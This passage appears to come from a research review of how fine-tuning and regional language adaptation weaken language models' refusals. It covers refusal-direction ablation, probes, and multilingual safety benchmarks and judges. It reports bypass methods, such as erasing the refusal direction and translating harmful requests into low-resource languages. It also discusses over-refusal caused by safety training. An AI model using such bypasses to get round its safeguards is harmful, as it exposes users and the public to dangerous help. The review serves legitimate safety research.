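For each of the eight starting models, the researchers trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A probe is a simple classifier that calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. The researchers then froze the probes and applied them to the fine-tuned versions, taking readings at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins. Earlier work, which *Minionese* also summarises, had found that a model represents harmfulness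 at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the template.

They measured how far apart the two groups of requests were in the probe's scores:

$$d' = \frac{\text{mean harmful score} - \text{mean harmless score}}{\text{spread of the scores}}$$

At the end of the request, every fine-tuned model had between 97% and 113% of the original separation, including a version of Ministral that answered 91.7% of the harmful requests. At the end of the template, the models whose refusals had weakened had a median of 38%, compared with 87% for the others. Models whose compliance had risen more tended to have less separation there (rank correlation −0.87).

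This helps explain, in terms of the model's internal state, why general instructions weaken refusals more than exam questions do. On a scale where the average harmless request is 0 and the average harmful one is 1, a question about robbing a bank originally scored 1.02 at the end of Llama's template. It scored 0.52 after training on the general instructions in Alpaca and 1.01 after training on school mathematics. In OLMo, the exception whose refusals weakened after mathematics, the separation at the end of the template fell to between 20% and 23%. Cao and colleagues don't know why one kind of data changes this state and another doesn't.

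These results also don't show that the change causes the loss of refusals. Some change at the end of the template is normal, because the model predicts the first token of its answer there. A probe for the length of the request, which has nothing to do with harm, kept only 72% of its separation in the models that still refused and 58% in the others. The result at the end of the request is slightly weaker for requests from other sources, where the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation.

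In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters extra refusal training until it answered none of their 330 harmful test requests. They then trained all its weights on 100 harmless examples, after which it gave harmful answers to 59.6% of the requests. Random examples were enough, so the damage didn't depend on a few unusual ones. In the fine-tuned model, the scores for words that begin a refusal still rose through the later layers, but the scores for words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and ended higher.

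They conclude that fine-tuning breaks the route from recognising harm to refusing, near the model's output. Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks:

- Sharpness measures how strongly the probability of a refusal reacts to small changes in the weights. In one matrix of the final layer it rose 11.2 times, against 1.2 times for answers to science questions. But the gradients behind this measure grow when the target text becomes less likely, so part of the rise may be a result of the lost refusals.
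- Copying the final layer's activation from the model before fine-tuning restored 96.9% of the original lead of refusal words over compliance words. That activation almost completely determines the next token, so copying it would restore the refusal wherever the damage had started.
- Making the answer begin with a refusal cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1%, which they take as a sign that the model's knowledge of harm survived. Qi and colleagues got the same 2.1% from a pretrained model with no refusal training at all.

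The training also damaged Llama more widely than the paper's description of mild degradation suggests, lowering its score on the MMLU knowledge test from 63.1% to 47.2%. The same experiment on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 is better evidence that harmless data can weaken refusals, because its MMLU score fell only from 73.7% to 68.7% while its rate of harmful answers rose from zero to 67.5%.

The probe results remain the strongest evidence that recognition survives. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also supports this, in a different setting. It found that when researchers insert the markers that normally open the assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer, the model's activations at those markers show clearer signs of harm the further the answer has gone. A model can apparently still recognize harm long after the point where it would normally refuse.

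### Is there a separate safety part to protect?

If a separate part of the model produced refusals, a developer could freeze that part and train the rest. Some studies suggest that this is nearly the case. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites one that traced safety in Llama models to 50 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, and another in which 5% of neurons had over 90% of the causal effect on safety.

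Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute that the part of a model responsible for safety can be isolated. In five Llama and Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters, they subtracted the pretrained weights from the safety-trained weights to find the directions in which post-training had changed the weights most. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each change that lay along those directions. This preserved more of both the new mathematical ability and the new harmfulness than keeping random directions did. When they trained on a mixture of both kinds of data and removed the part of the change along the same directions, ability and harmfulness fell together.

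So the weight changes that matter for safety also matter for learning in general, which helps explain why harmless training can affect a model's refusals. This overlap is also consistent with the success of Source-Shielded Updates, which froze weights based on their activity in ordinary conversation, not on any link to safety.

Ponkshe and colleagues make a similar claim about activations. They conclude that safety isn't linearly separable because harmful prompts and mathematics prompts occupy overlapping subspaces. This evidence is less convincing, since two groups can share a subspace and still be easy to tell apart. In the two-number example, the harmful and harmless requests each span the whole plane, so their subspaces overlap completely, yet one group averages 7.8 along the refusal direction and the other 2.8. The results do count against the existence of a part of the model that handles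 only safety, but they don't contradict the findings about the refusal direction or the probes.

### Do languages share one refusal mechanism?

Portuguese and Hindi training data made a small Llama model answer harmful English requests more often, as the previous section described. That would make sense if the model used the same mechanism to refuse in every language.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found good evidence in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that languages share a refusal direction. They translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages and calculated refusal directions from several of them. Erasing the German, Chinese or Thai direction raised compliance to around 90% or more in every language where the models had refused reliably. The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel.

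However, the models separated harmful from harmless requests less well outside English, so the shared mechanism often received a weaker signal. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Yoruba was the only language in the study with very weak refusals in all three models.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the work with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The last column gives the silhouette score, which is higher when harmful and harmless requests form more clearly separated groups.

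| Language | Compliance | Compliance after adding the English refusal direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | – | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

Belarusian behaves much like English, while Bashkir and Tajik are only loosely connected to the English mechanism. The compliance figures probably overstate the danger, because Ivanova counts every answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, which could include confused answers. By a separate measure, 16% of attacks in Belarusian succeeded.

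Ivanova concludes that directions calculated from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusals in any language. That seems too strong for Tajik, since erasing the Tajik direction raised compliance from about 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English. It had no effect in Tajik itself, where the model already refused almost nothing. In a region with a language like this, the model has few refusals to lose, and developers would have to train it to refuse.

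Training can weaken refusals more in one language than in another, even when both rely on the same mechanism. In the two-number example, suppose that the model refuses any request scoring above 5.3. Harmful requests average 7.8 in English but only 6.0 in Portuguese, because the model separates them from harmless ones less well in Portuguese. Training that lowers every score by 1 leaves the English average at 6.8, still well above the threshold, but brings the Portuguese average down to 5.0, which is below it. An English test would show little change, even though many Portuguese refusals had disappeared.

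This explanation can't be complete, because the 4-billion-parameter Gemma became more compliant in Portuguese and less compliant in English after the same training. Part of the mechanism is probably specific to each language. Refusals begin with different words in different languages, so Wang and colleagues had to compile a separate list of openings for each. Training on Portuguese examples directly changes how the model begins its Portuguese answers, but affects its English openings only through whatever the two languages share.

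These explanations have not been tested for regional adaptation. Wang et al. and Ivanova studied chatbots as released by their developers, while Cao et al. and Guo et al. fine-tuned and tested models only in English. A useful next experiment would be to apply the frozen probes from Cao et al. to a model before and after Portuguese training, using harmful requests in both Portuguese and English.

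## How safe are released regional models, adapted or trained from scratch?

Released regional models vary widely in safety, and whether a model was adapted or trained from scratch doesn't predict how safe it is. On one Indonesian test, two adapted models gave unsafe answers to 19% and 37% of the prompts, while some general models stayed under 10%. Adapted models for Bulgarian did as well as good general ones. Models trained from scratch vary just as much. The most likely explanation is how much safety training each developer did at the end of the process, but nobody seems to have tested this with everything else held equal. All the regional models below have 70 billion parameters or fewer, so the results are only weak evidence about regional versions of frontier models.

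### Ten models on one Indonesian test

For *IndoSafety*, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) wrote and collected 2,514 prompts in formal Indonesian. Of these, 1,042 deal specifically with Indonesia, including its religions, separatist movements and beliefs about the supernatural. The rest are general harmful requests translated from English, which a native speaker edited to fit the country. For example, a question about a US social security number became one about an Indonesian identity number, and an uncle called DeShawn was renamed Slamet.

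The team also put 500 of the prompts into colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Together with the originals, these made a second set of 2,500 prompts in five language varieties. GPT-4o judged each answer using a short list of yes/no questions for each kind of risk, and an answer was classed as unsafe if any question got a "yes".

A response counts as unsafe here if, for example, it complies with a harmful request, presents a supernatural claim as proven science, or takes one side in an unresolved historical dispute. A model can pass without refusing, for instance by correcting a false claim in the question.

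The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers. The first column of results covers the 2,014 prompts that the team didn't reuse in the second set, and each of the other columns covers 500. A dash means the model doesn't support that language, so the team didn't test it.

| Model | Built for | First set | Formal | Colloquial | Javanese | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | General use | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 | – | – |
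| Claude 3 Haiku | General use | 8.6 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | General use | 11.4 | 11.4 | 13.2 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | General use | 11.6 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | General use | 21.1 | 15.0 | 18.2 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General use | 24.4 | 19.8 | 19.8 | – | – |
| SeaLLMs v3 7B | Southeast Asia | 8.5 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 14.0 | – |
| SEA-LION v3 | Southeast Asia | 13.3 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 25.8 |
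| SahabatAI 9B | Indonesia | 19.3 | 13.6 | 19.8 | 26.6 | 34.8 |
| Sailor2 8B | Southeast Asia | 36.7 | 40.2 | 32.8 | 39.2 | 35.6 |

The four regional models span almost the whole range of results among the ten models. SeaLLMs did about as well as Claude 3 Haiku, and Sailor2 did by far the worst. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their successors may behave differently.

### Did the regional models lose their safeguards?

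Each regional model can be compared, with caution, with the general model it seems to have come from. SahabatAI almost certainly comes from Gemma 2 9B, because its file name begins with "gemma2-9b-cpt", and "cpt" is a common abbreviation for continued pretraining. It gave nearly four times as many unsafe answers as Google's own chat version of Gemma. Sailor2 probably comes from Qwen2.5, although Azmi and colleagues don't say so, and its unsafe rate was 1.7 times that of Qwen2.5 7B.

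Whether SEA-LION is safer than the model it was adapted from depends on which model that was. A footnote in the paper gives the file name of an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama, but the results call it a 9B model, which is the size of Gemma 2. SEA-LION's unsafe rate of 13.3% is well below Llama 3.1's 24.4% but more than double Gemma 2's 5.2%. The footnote is probably the better guide, since it gives the exact file, but it is too uncertain to support an argument about regional adaptation.

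Even a correct pairing doesn't show that adaptation weakened a model's safeguards. The general models in the table are finished chatbots whose refusals come from post-training by Google, Alibaba or Meta, while the regional developers did their own post-training. If SahabatAI's developers started from the pretrained version of Gemma 2, the model they adapted never had Google's safety training, and the gap between 5.2% and 19.3% shows only that Google's training worked better than theirs. If they started from the chat version, adaptation could have caused some of the gap by weakening Google's safeguards.

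Separating the two causes would require testing the same chatbot before and after regional training, as the Basque project did with a few dozen prompts. For a ministry choosing a model, though, the cause matters less than how safe the model is. A regional model can be much less safe than a general model of the same size, and being adapted from a safe model doesn't guarantee that it is safe.

### Worse in the languages that need a regional model

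SahabatAI gave unsafe answers to 13.6% of the prompts in formal Indonesian and 34.8% of the same prompts in Sundanese. SEA-LION's rate also more than doubled. The rates for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku rose by only a few percentage points, so both were far safer in Javanese and Sundanese than these two regional models. GPT-4o's rate was highest in Minangkabau, at 19.2%, compared with 9.6% for Claude.

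Azmi and colleagues also checked whether a model failed on the same prompts in different varieties. For each pair of varieties, they took the prompts that a model failed in at least one and calculated the share that it failed in both. This share averaged 53% for Sailor2 and 34% for SahabatAI. Testing SahabatAI only in formal Indonesian would therefore miss many of the prompts it fails in Sundanese.

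The Indonesian model wasn't especially good on Indonesian subjects either, giving unsafe answers to between 25% and 45% of the prompts about them, depending on the variety. The paper's examples include bad answers about Kejawen, a Javanese spiritual tradition, and Kuda Lumping, a trance dance. More local training text might make such failures more common, because much of what people write about spirits assumes that they exist. The study doesn't test that idea, but it is a reason not to assume that training a model on more local text will make its answers about local subjects more tactful.

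### Two thousand examples repaired most of Sailor2

Azmi and colleagues then tried to make the worst model, Sailor2, safer. They had GPT-4o write a safe response to each of the 2,014 prompts left over from the second set, either a refusal with an explanation or a firm rejection of a prejudice in the question. They trained Sailor2 on these examples for one pass, using LoRA. All the examples were in formal Indonesian.

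After the repair, Sailor2's unsafe answers fell from 201 to 35 out of 500 in formal Indonesian, and from 164 to 29 in colloquial Indonesian. They also fell from 196 to 45 in Javanese and from 178 to 45 in Sundanese, even though the training data contained neither language. Sailor2's unsafe rate in Javanese was then 9.0%, lower than GPT-4o's 11.0%.

The repair worked much better for some kinds of risk than for others. These are the results in formal Indonesian:

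| Kind of risk | Prompts | Unsafe before | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate and adult content | 74 | 16 | 0 |
| Mental health, over-reliance and treating the chatbot as human | 38 | 20 | 8 |
| Private or sensitive information | 86 | 36 | 0 |
| Crime, unethical acts and disinformation campaigns | 125 | 39 | 1 |
| False or misleading information | 54 | 33 | 15 |
| Indonesian subjects | 123 | 57 | 11 |

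Help with crime and similar acts almost disappeared, while more than a quarter of the answers in the misinformation group were still unsafe. That makes sense, because a model can learn to refuse requests for help with fraud from a few hundred examples, but to avoid repeating a false belief about medicine, it has to know the right answer.

The repair barely lowered Sailor2's scores on six tests of Indonesian knowledge, culture and reasoning. The largest drop was 0.9 points, on a test about proverbs. So Sailor2's high unsafe rate probably came from too little safety training, and its developers could have fixed much of the problem before release with little loss in performance.

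There are three reasons to discount the result somewhat. The training and test prompts came from the same collection and share subjects and phrasing, so a model could learn to recognise the style of the test. GPT-4o both wrote the training answers and judged the results, and it may favour answers that resemble its own. The test also contains no harmless prompts that look dangerous. Every training example showed the model how to respond to a harmful prompt, which can easily teach over-refusal, and tests of knowledge wouldn't detect it. For example, a repaired Sailor2 might refuse to tell a student how the Indonesian police investigate fraud.

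### Newer models in Arabic

In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on three newer regional models built for Arabic (ALLaM 2, Fanar 2 and Karnak 1) and on Qwen 3.8, a general multilingual model. They assembled 8,270 harmful prompts in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and had a model translate each into Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic. They gave all 49,620 versions to all four models.

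The table shows the share of answers that Qwen3Guard, an automatic judge, labelled unsafe or "controversial", its label for answers whose harm depends on context. The last two columns average over eleven kinds of harm, so rare kinds count as much as common ones.

| Model | Parameters | All prompts | By kind of harm, standard Arabic | By kind of harm, dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 | 27 billion | about 2.6% | 1.3% | 3.4–5.9% |
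| ALLaM 2 | 7 billion | 4.4% | 7.4% | 6.6% on average |
| Fanar 2 | 27 billion | 9.2% | 11.4% | 12.9% on average |
| Karnak 1 | 41 billion | 19.8% | 21.5% | 25.4% on average |

The general model did best, and Karnak, the largest Arabic model, did worst. On requests about chemical, biological and similar weapons, the judge flagged 42.9% of Karnak's answers in standard Arabic and 59.3% in Lebanese Arabic. Karnak's developer describes it as "depth-extended", which suggests that it is one of the few models that have had layers added.

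ALLaM showed no clear overall change in safety between standard Arabic and the dialects, but Fanar and Karnak were less safe in the dialects, even though handling dialects is much of a regional model's purpose. Qwen also got worse, mostly on requests to infringe copyright, where its failure rate rose from 3.0% in standard Arabic to as much as 33.1% in the dialects. ALLaM's failure rate on these requests also rose, from 22.9% to 40.4% in Moroccan Arabic. A low overall rate can therefore hide one kind of request that a model handles badly in the dialect people speak.

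These results come from one judge, Qwen3Guard. A second judge, PolyGuard, ranked the models differently, with Karnak first and ALLaM last, but it flagged only 7% of the answers that human annotators had labelled unsafe, compared with 89% for Qwen3Guard.

Fanar did much better in *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026), which put 500 harmful prompts in Arabic dialects to seven models. Fanar 2 gave unsafe answers to five of them (1.0%). The other models' rates ranged from 0.2% to 4.6%, with GPT-4o mini the worst. The paper concludes that adapting a model to Arabic does not necessarily weaken its safety, and one safe adapted model is enough to support that. But the test didn't include Fanar's starting model, so adaptation could still have weakened Fanar's refusals.

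The gap between Fanar's 1.0% and 9.2% shows that a single figure means little outside its own test. The two tests use different prompts and judges. Part of the gap also comes from counting "controversial" answers as unsafe. Without them, Fanar's rate in the larger test falls to 4.2%.

Fanar doesn't seem to get its low rates by refusing everything. In *Fanar 2.0* (2026), its developers report that it was the best of the models they compared at avoiding unnecessary refusals. Developers choose which tests to publish, but this one measures something the larger Arabic test can't, because that test contains only harmful prompts.

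### Refusals that were weak to begin with

In some languages, the starting model refuses few harmful requests, so adaptation has little refusal behaviour to damage. For *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) went through about 1,500 papers and analysed 50, with particular attention to African languages. In the best-known result they report, from 2023, translating harmful English requests into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards up to 79% of the time, compared with below 15% for languages with plenty of training text. A 2024 study found harmful answers about three times as likely in low-resource languages.

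Those figures are from models that developers have long since replaced, but the explanation for them is less dated. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, safety training mainly helps in languages that were common in the model's pretraining data, and much less in others. This fits the repair of Sailor2, whose new caution carried over from Indonesian to Javanese and Sundanese, which the model already supported. A language that was rare in the pretraining data might not benefit in the same way.

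The review also covers a 2025 experiment by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which fine-tuning on harmless data in new languages, even invented ones, weakened refusals. Adapting a model to a small language can therefore weaken refusals that were already weak. People in the region may have no good way to detect this because, according to the review, far fewer safety tests exist for African languages than for languages from other parts of the world.

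As with the smaller Basque chatbot, a model may comply with few harmful prompts before adaptation only because it has a poor grasp of the language. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), an untuned model refused all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, but a judge rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality and 0.4% as high quality. The model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts, so its refusals mostly reflected poor Hausa.

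*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that models rejected up to 69% of harmful prompts in English but as few as 0% in Yoruba. They often failed to reject the Yoruba prompts because they didn't understand them, and in those cases they didn't give usable harmful answers. In Nigerian Pidgin, when models engaged with the prompts, up to 50% of their responses contained harmful content.

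Whether a regional model is safe enough depends on what people would otherwise use. A Hausa chatbot that answers 10% of harmful requests is less safe than the best English chatbots, but it may be safer than a general model that describes a poisonous product as harmless when asked in Hausa. Lemofouet and colleagues describe such a case with gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models.

### A new model has no refusals to inherit

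A model trained from scratch has no earlier refusal training to lose. Its pretraining text contains some refusals, such as those in novels and forum posts, but far too few to teach it to refuse harmful requests, as the pretrained Llama 2's harmful answers showed. Its developers must therefore teach it when to refuse in every relevant language, and then check that it does.

The Swiss model Apertus 1.5 got much of its caution from preference training, in addition to the small number of refusals in its supervised training. Xu and colleagues started with about 246,000 prompts, some of them about safety, from a public collection by the Allen Institute for AI. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they had 24 other models write answers and a large Qwen model score each answer for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and following instructions. They then paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring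 answers to each prompt for training.

In the second round, the only one the 8-billion-parameter model went through, the Swiss model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a smaller Qwen model picked the best and worst by helpfulness alone. Preference training raised the average safety score by 3.9 points for the smaller Swiss model and 5.4 for the larger.

None of the scores directly measured whether an answer was harmful. Refusals still became much more common, so the Qwen judges presumably rated refusing a dangerous request as more helpful than answering it. A country that trains its own model to be independent may therefore still let foreign models shape when its model refuses, though it can choose which models to use as judges. In this case they came from a Chinese company.

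The Swiss team added a stage of its own to bring the 8-billion-parameter model into line with the Apertus charter, a statement of the values the model should follow. It used 8,354 prompts on sensitive subjects and worked like this:

1. The model answers a prompt.
2. A Qwen judge reads the answer together with the charter and writes advice on how to follow the charter more closely.
3. The program calculates how the model's probabilities for each token of its answer would change if it had seen the advice.
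4. Training moves the model towards those new probabilities, without showing it the advice.

One size of the national model received a safety training stage that took two hours on 128 chips. The 70-billion-parameter size was released without it because, in early trials, the stage made the model worse at mathematics. After the release, the team traced the problem to mismatched settings for splitting text into tokens, so the difference in safety training was partly due to a configuration error. A team that adapts a finished chatbot can make similar mistakes, but it starts with refusal behavior that another team has already debugged.

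The hard part is deciding what the model should refuse, finding prompts that cover those cases in the right languages and noticing when something has gone wrong, not finding the computing time. The second round of preference training for the larger model took under 12 hours on 144 machines with four chips each. That is at most about 6,900 GPU-hours, roughly a thousandth of what pretraining the original Apertus took.

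*Apertus* reports that the first generation of Apertus models refused direct harmful requests about as reliably as other fully open models (those whose training data is also public), and more reliably than most of the tested models released with only their weights public, apart from Qwen. The first generation did worse than most fully open models on the full HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests that includes jailbreaks. The second generation also remains vulnerable to jailbreaks, as described earlier.

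The Swiss model, Apertus 8B, was also less safe when harmful requests included local details. Neuwinger and colleagues compared plain translations of harmful requests with versions that name a real local group, institution or event. Apertus complied with the local versions more often in every language they show, while most of the other models complied with them less often in most languages. Apertus was trained on more than 1,800 languages, so this suggests that pretraining on a language doesn't by itself teach a model which local names call for caution.

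### Testing refusals in Arabic

The developers of Jais, the Arabic model trained from scratch in Abu Dhabi, also had to build its safeguards from scratch. According to *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (2024), they trained the first chat version, *Jais-chat*, for safety on instruction examples based on Do-Not-Answer, a set of risky questions in English.

For the second generation, *Jais 2* describes a test with about 5,800 Arabic prompts. Around 2,700 are general prompts that native speakers translated from Chinese into English and then into Arabic, replacing names such as Haoran with Omar. The other 3,100 or so cover regional subjects such as governance, repression and human rights.

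The Jais team reran the test with its original judge, GPT-4o, and found that many of the answers marked unsafe were acceptable. The team rewrote one of the judge's questions about regional subjects, which had been whether the model refused to answer. This may well have made the test fairer, since a calm account of a border dispute can be better than a refusal. But when a developer changes the marking scheme for its own model, the result is harder to compare with other developers' results.

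The tests also share a source. The Indonesian test took many of its general prompts from Do-Not-Answer, and the Arabic test comes from a Chinese adaptation of it. A model trained on Do-Not-Answer, as the Jais team's first chatbot was, will probably score well on the tests derived from it in other languages without being equally safe on questions from other sources.

### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

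One European test, *Schützen* (2026), includes both adapted models and models trained from scratch. It gave general and regional models 3,978 prompts in German and the same number in Bulgarian. The paper states the origin of only one regional family, BgGPT, whose developers adapted Gemma 2 through continued pretraining and instruction tuning in Bulgarian. Other sources generally describe EuroLLM and LLaMmlein as trained from scratch, and the two Leo models as adaptations of Mistral and Llama 2.

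| Model | Route | Unsafe, German | Unsafe, Bulgarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| BgGPT 27B | Adapted | – | 0.4% |
| BgGPT 9B | Adapted | – | 0.7% |
| BgGPT 2.6B | Adapted | – | 1.6% |
| Leo Mistral 7B | Adapted | 1.7% | – |
| Leo 13B | Adapted | 2.4% | – |
| EuroLLM 9B | From scratch | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| LLaMmlein 7B | From scratch | 15.4% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General model | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | General model | 2.6% | 2.6% |

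EuroLLM was about as safe as the adapted models, while LLaMmlein was much less safe than every other model in the table, with 29% of its answers unsafe in its weakest area. Only these two models were trained from scratch, which is too few to show whether that route or adaptation is safer on average. The results do show that a model trained from scratch can be about as safe as an adapted one, but that it can be very unsafe without enough safety training.

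The low figures probably understate the true rates. A quarter of the prompts are harmless questions that contain words like "bomb", and almost any model answers these safely. The judge, Llama Guard 3, also missed most of the answers that human annotators considered unsafe. Differences of a point or so therefore mean nothing, but LLaMmlein's result is far enough from the rest that these problems don't explain the gap.

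BgGPT and SahabatAI both come from Gemma 2, but their safety results differ. The 9-billion-parameter BgGPT gave about half as many unsafe answers as Llama 3.1 8B on the Bulgarian test, while SahabatAI gave about four-fifths as many as the same Llama model on the Indonesian one. BgGPT's two larger versions gave no unsafe answers about Bulgarian subjects, whereas SahabatAI did badly on Indonesian subjects. The tests and judges are too different for a precise comparison, but the pattern is what one would expect if the developer's own post-training matters more than the choice of starting model.

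For a proper comparison, one team would pretrain a new model and adapt an existing chatbot of the same size to the same language, then apply the same safety examples to both. Longpre and colleagues did something close to this for loss, but no one appears to have done it for refusals. Paying for both routes would be expensive, and a government that has just paid for one has little reason to pay for the other only to check its choice.

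## How far can tests of a localised model's safety be trusted?

A good test can show that an adapted model gives more harmful answers than before, but its estimate of how many more is much less reliable. In the most closely checked experiment on fine-tuning with harmless data, native speakers confirmed that harmful answers in Korean increased, but only by about 40% to 75% as much as an automatic judge had estimated. Tests can also miss harm, especially in languages the judge handles poorly and on subjects that need local knowledge.

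### How errors get into a test

Testers usually collect harmful prompts in English, translate them and give them to the model before and after adaptation. A judge then labels each answer. The judge is normally a guard model or a general chatbot with written instructions, since people would take a long time to read thousands of answers.

A bad translation can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, or into nonsense. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed 1.9 million answers to MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages, and traced some of the most extreme gaps between languages to severe mistranslations, which native speakers confirmed. Even an accurately translated prompt can be a poor test if the law differs where it is used. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint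 exercise by government AI safety institutes in which one Cantonese prompt about copyright concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The annotators judged the answers by Canadian law, under which the poem's copyright had already expired.

Incoherent answers cause a different problem. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used GPT-4o to grade an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot's answers to MultiJail. In Swahili, it graded 88 as safe, 129 as unsafe and 94 as invalid. Counting the invalid answers as safe gives a compliance rate of 41%, while excluding them gives 59%. If a developer improved the model's Swahili so that every answer was valid, and the same share of valid answers was unsafe, the reported rate would rise to 59% even though the model was no more willing to help with harmful requests. *TukaBench* (2026),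 a test for African languages, avoids this by giving answers that miss the point a separate label.

The judge may also misclassify answers. Vij and colleagues compared an automatic judge with human annotators in ten languages. The two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 6.7% in Korean, so the judge isn't necessarily reliable in a language with plenty of text online. They disagreed most often when the model opened with a warning but then gave the harmful content, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. In Swahili, the judge failed to recognise an answer beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal. Human reviewers were also inconsistent. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds on a second reading.

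Researchers often skip the check that would reveal such errors. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used language models as judges and found eight in which the judge was never compared with people or known correct answers. In another paper, researchers used a judge in five languages but checked it against people only in English.

A judge's errors do the most damage when adaptation changes them. Suppose a share $h$ of a model's answers is harmful, and the judge flags a share $s$ of the harmful answers and a share $f$ of the safe ones. The measured rate is

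$$m = sh + f(1-h)$$

With $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.05$, a true rise in harmful answers from 10% to 20% appears as a rise from 12.5% to 20%, so the test understates the increase. Now suppose that the true rate stays at 10%, but the adapted model's writing style leads the judge to flag more harmless answers, raising $f$ to 0.10. The measured rate then rises from 12.5% to 17%, which falsely suggests a loss of safety.

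### A harmless fine-tune in three languages

In their Korean experiment, Nikkumbh and colleagues tried to separate real harm from this kind of error. Hawkins and colleagues had relied on an automatic judge, but Nikkumbh's team also had people read the answers without knowing which version of the model had written them.

The researchers started from Tiny Aya Global, a chatbot with 3.35 billion parameters. They trained it with LoRA for three passes over 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese (1,800 examples in total), using three random seeds. Each version then received 291 MultiJail requests in the three training languages and in Swahili. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard labelled the answers, and those it labelled unsafe or controversial count as flagged.

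The team preregistered its main hypotheses, which means writing them down before running the tests. One was that the flagged rate would rise more in Korean than in English. The team had already seen the result for one seed, so only the other two seeds tested this prediction, and both agreed with it.

The table shows averages over the three seeds. The last column comes from 250 prompts per language that look dangerous but are harmless, taken from a test called XSTest.

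| Language | Flagged before, harmful prompts | Change in flagged rate | Change in refusal rate | Change in flagged rate, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.9% | +0.9 points | −5.3 points | +3.7 points |
| Korean | 5.2% | +12.7 points | −10.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Chinese | 8.6% | +4.4 points | −8.1 points | +7.5 points |
| Swahili (not in training) | 6.2% | +0.3 points | −9.3 points | +2.5 points |

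The Korean flagged rate reached an average of 17.9%, ranging from 15.5% to 19.2% across seeds. The change in the English flagged rate was too small to distinguish from chance, but English refusals fell, so the fine-tune had still changed the model's behaviour in English.

Seven of the 30 Korean training examples in a spot check had failed, so bad data could have explained the rise in the Korean flagged rate. The team removed all the Korean examples and replaced most of them with extra English and Chinese ones, but the rate still rose to between 18.2% and 18.6%. Fine-tuning on 600 English examples alone raised it by 8 points. The original fine-tune also raised the flagged rate by 11.7 points in Thai and 9.4 in Javanese, though the training data included neither language. A developer who tests only the languages used in training could therefore miss the largest changes.

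General damage to the model was another possible explanation, since its score for ordinary tasks fell from 6.32 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale. However, random changes to the weights, as large as the fine-tune's, barely affected the Korean flagged rate. When the team trained the model to summarise news, it got better at summarising and the Korean flagged rate rose by 4.5 points, with no overall change on harmless Korean prompts. General damage can't be ruled out completely, because the score for ordinary tasks also fell after the summarisation training.

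The Swahili result is much less reassuring than it looks, because nobody on the team reads Swahili and the guard had missed the team's standard of 80% agreement with labels made from English translations. The team machine-translated the Swahili answers that the guard had passed into English and judged them again. Counting answers flagged in either round, the rate was 17.9% before fine-tuning and about 27% after. This suggests a rise of about 9 points, where the guard alone found almost none. Both rates may be too high, since the second round could only add flags and nobody checked the translations.

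### What the Korean readers found

One of the authors read answers from before and after fine-tuning without knowing which were which. On 94 prompts, the author marked 1 answer unsafe from before fine-tuning and 5 from after. On another 145 prompts, the counts were 5 and 11. Both counts were higher after fine-tuning, but neither difference was statistically significant.

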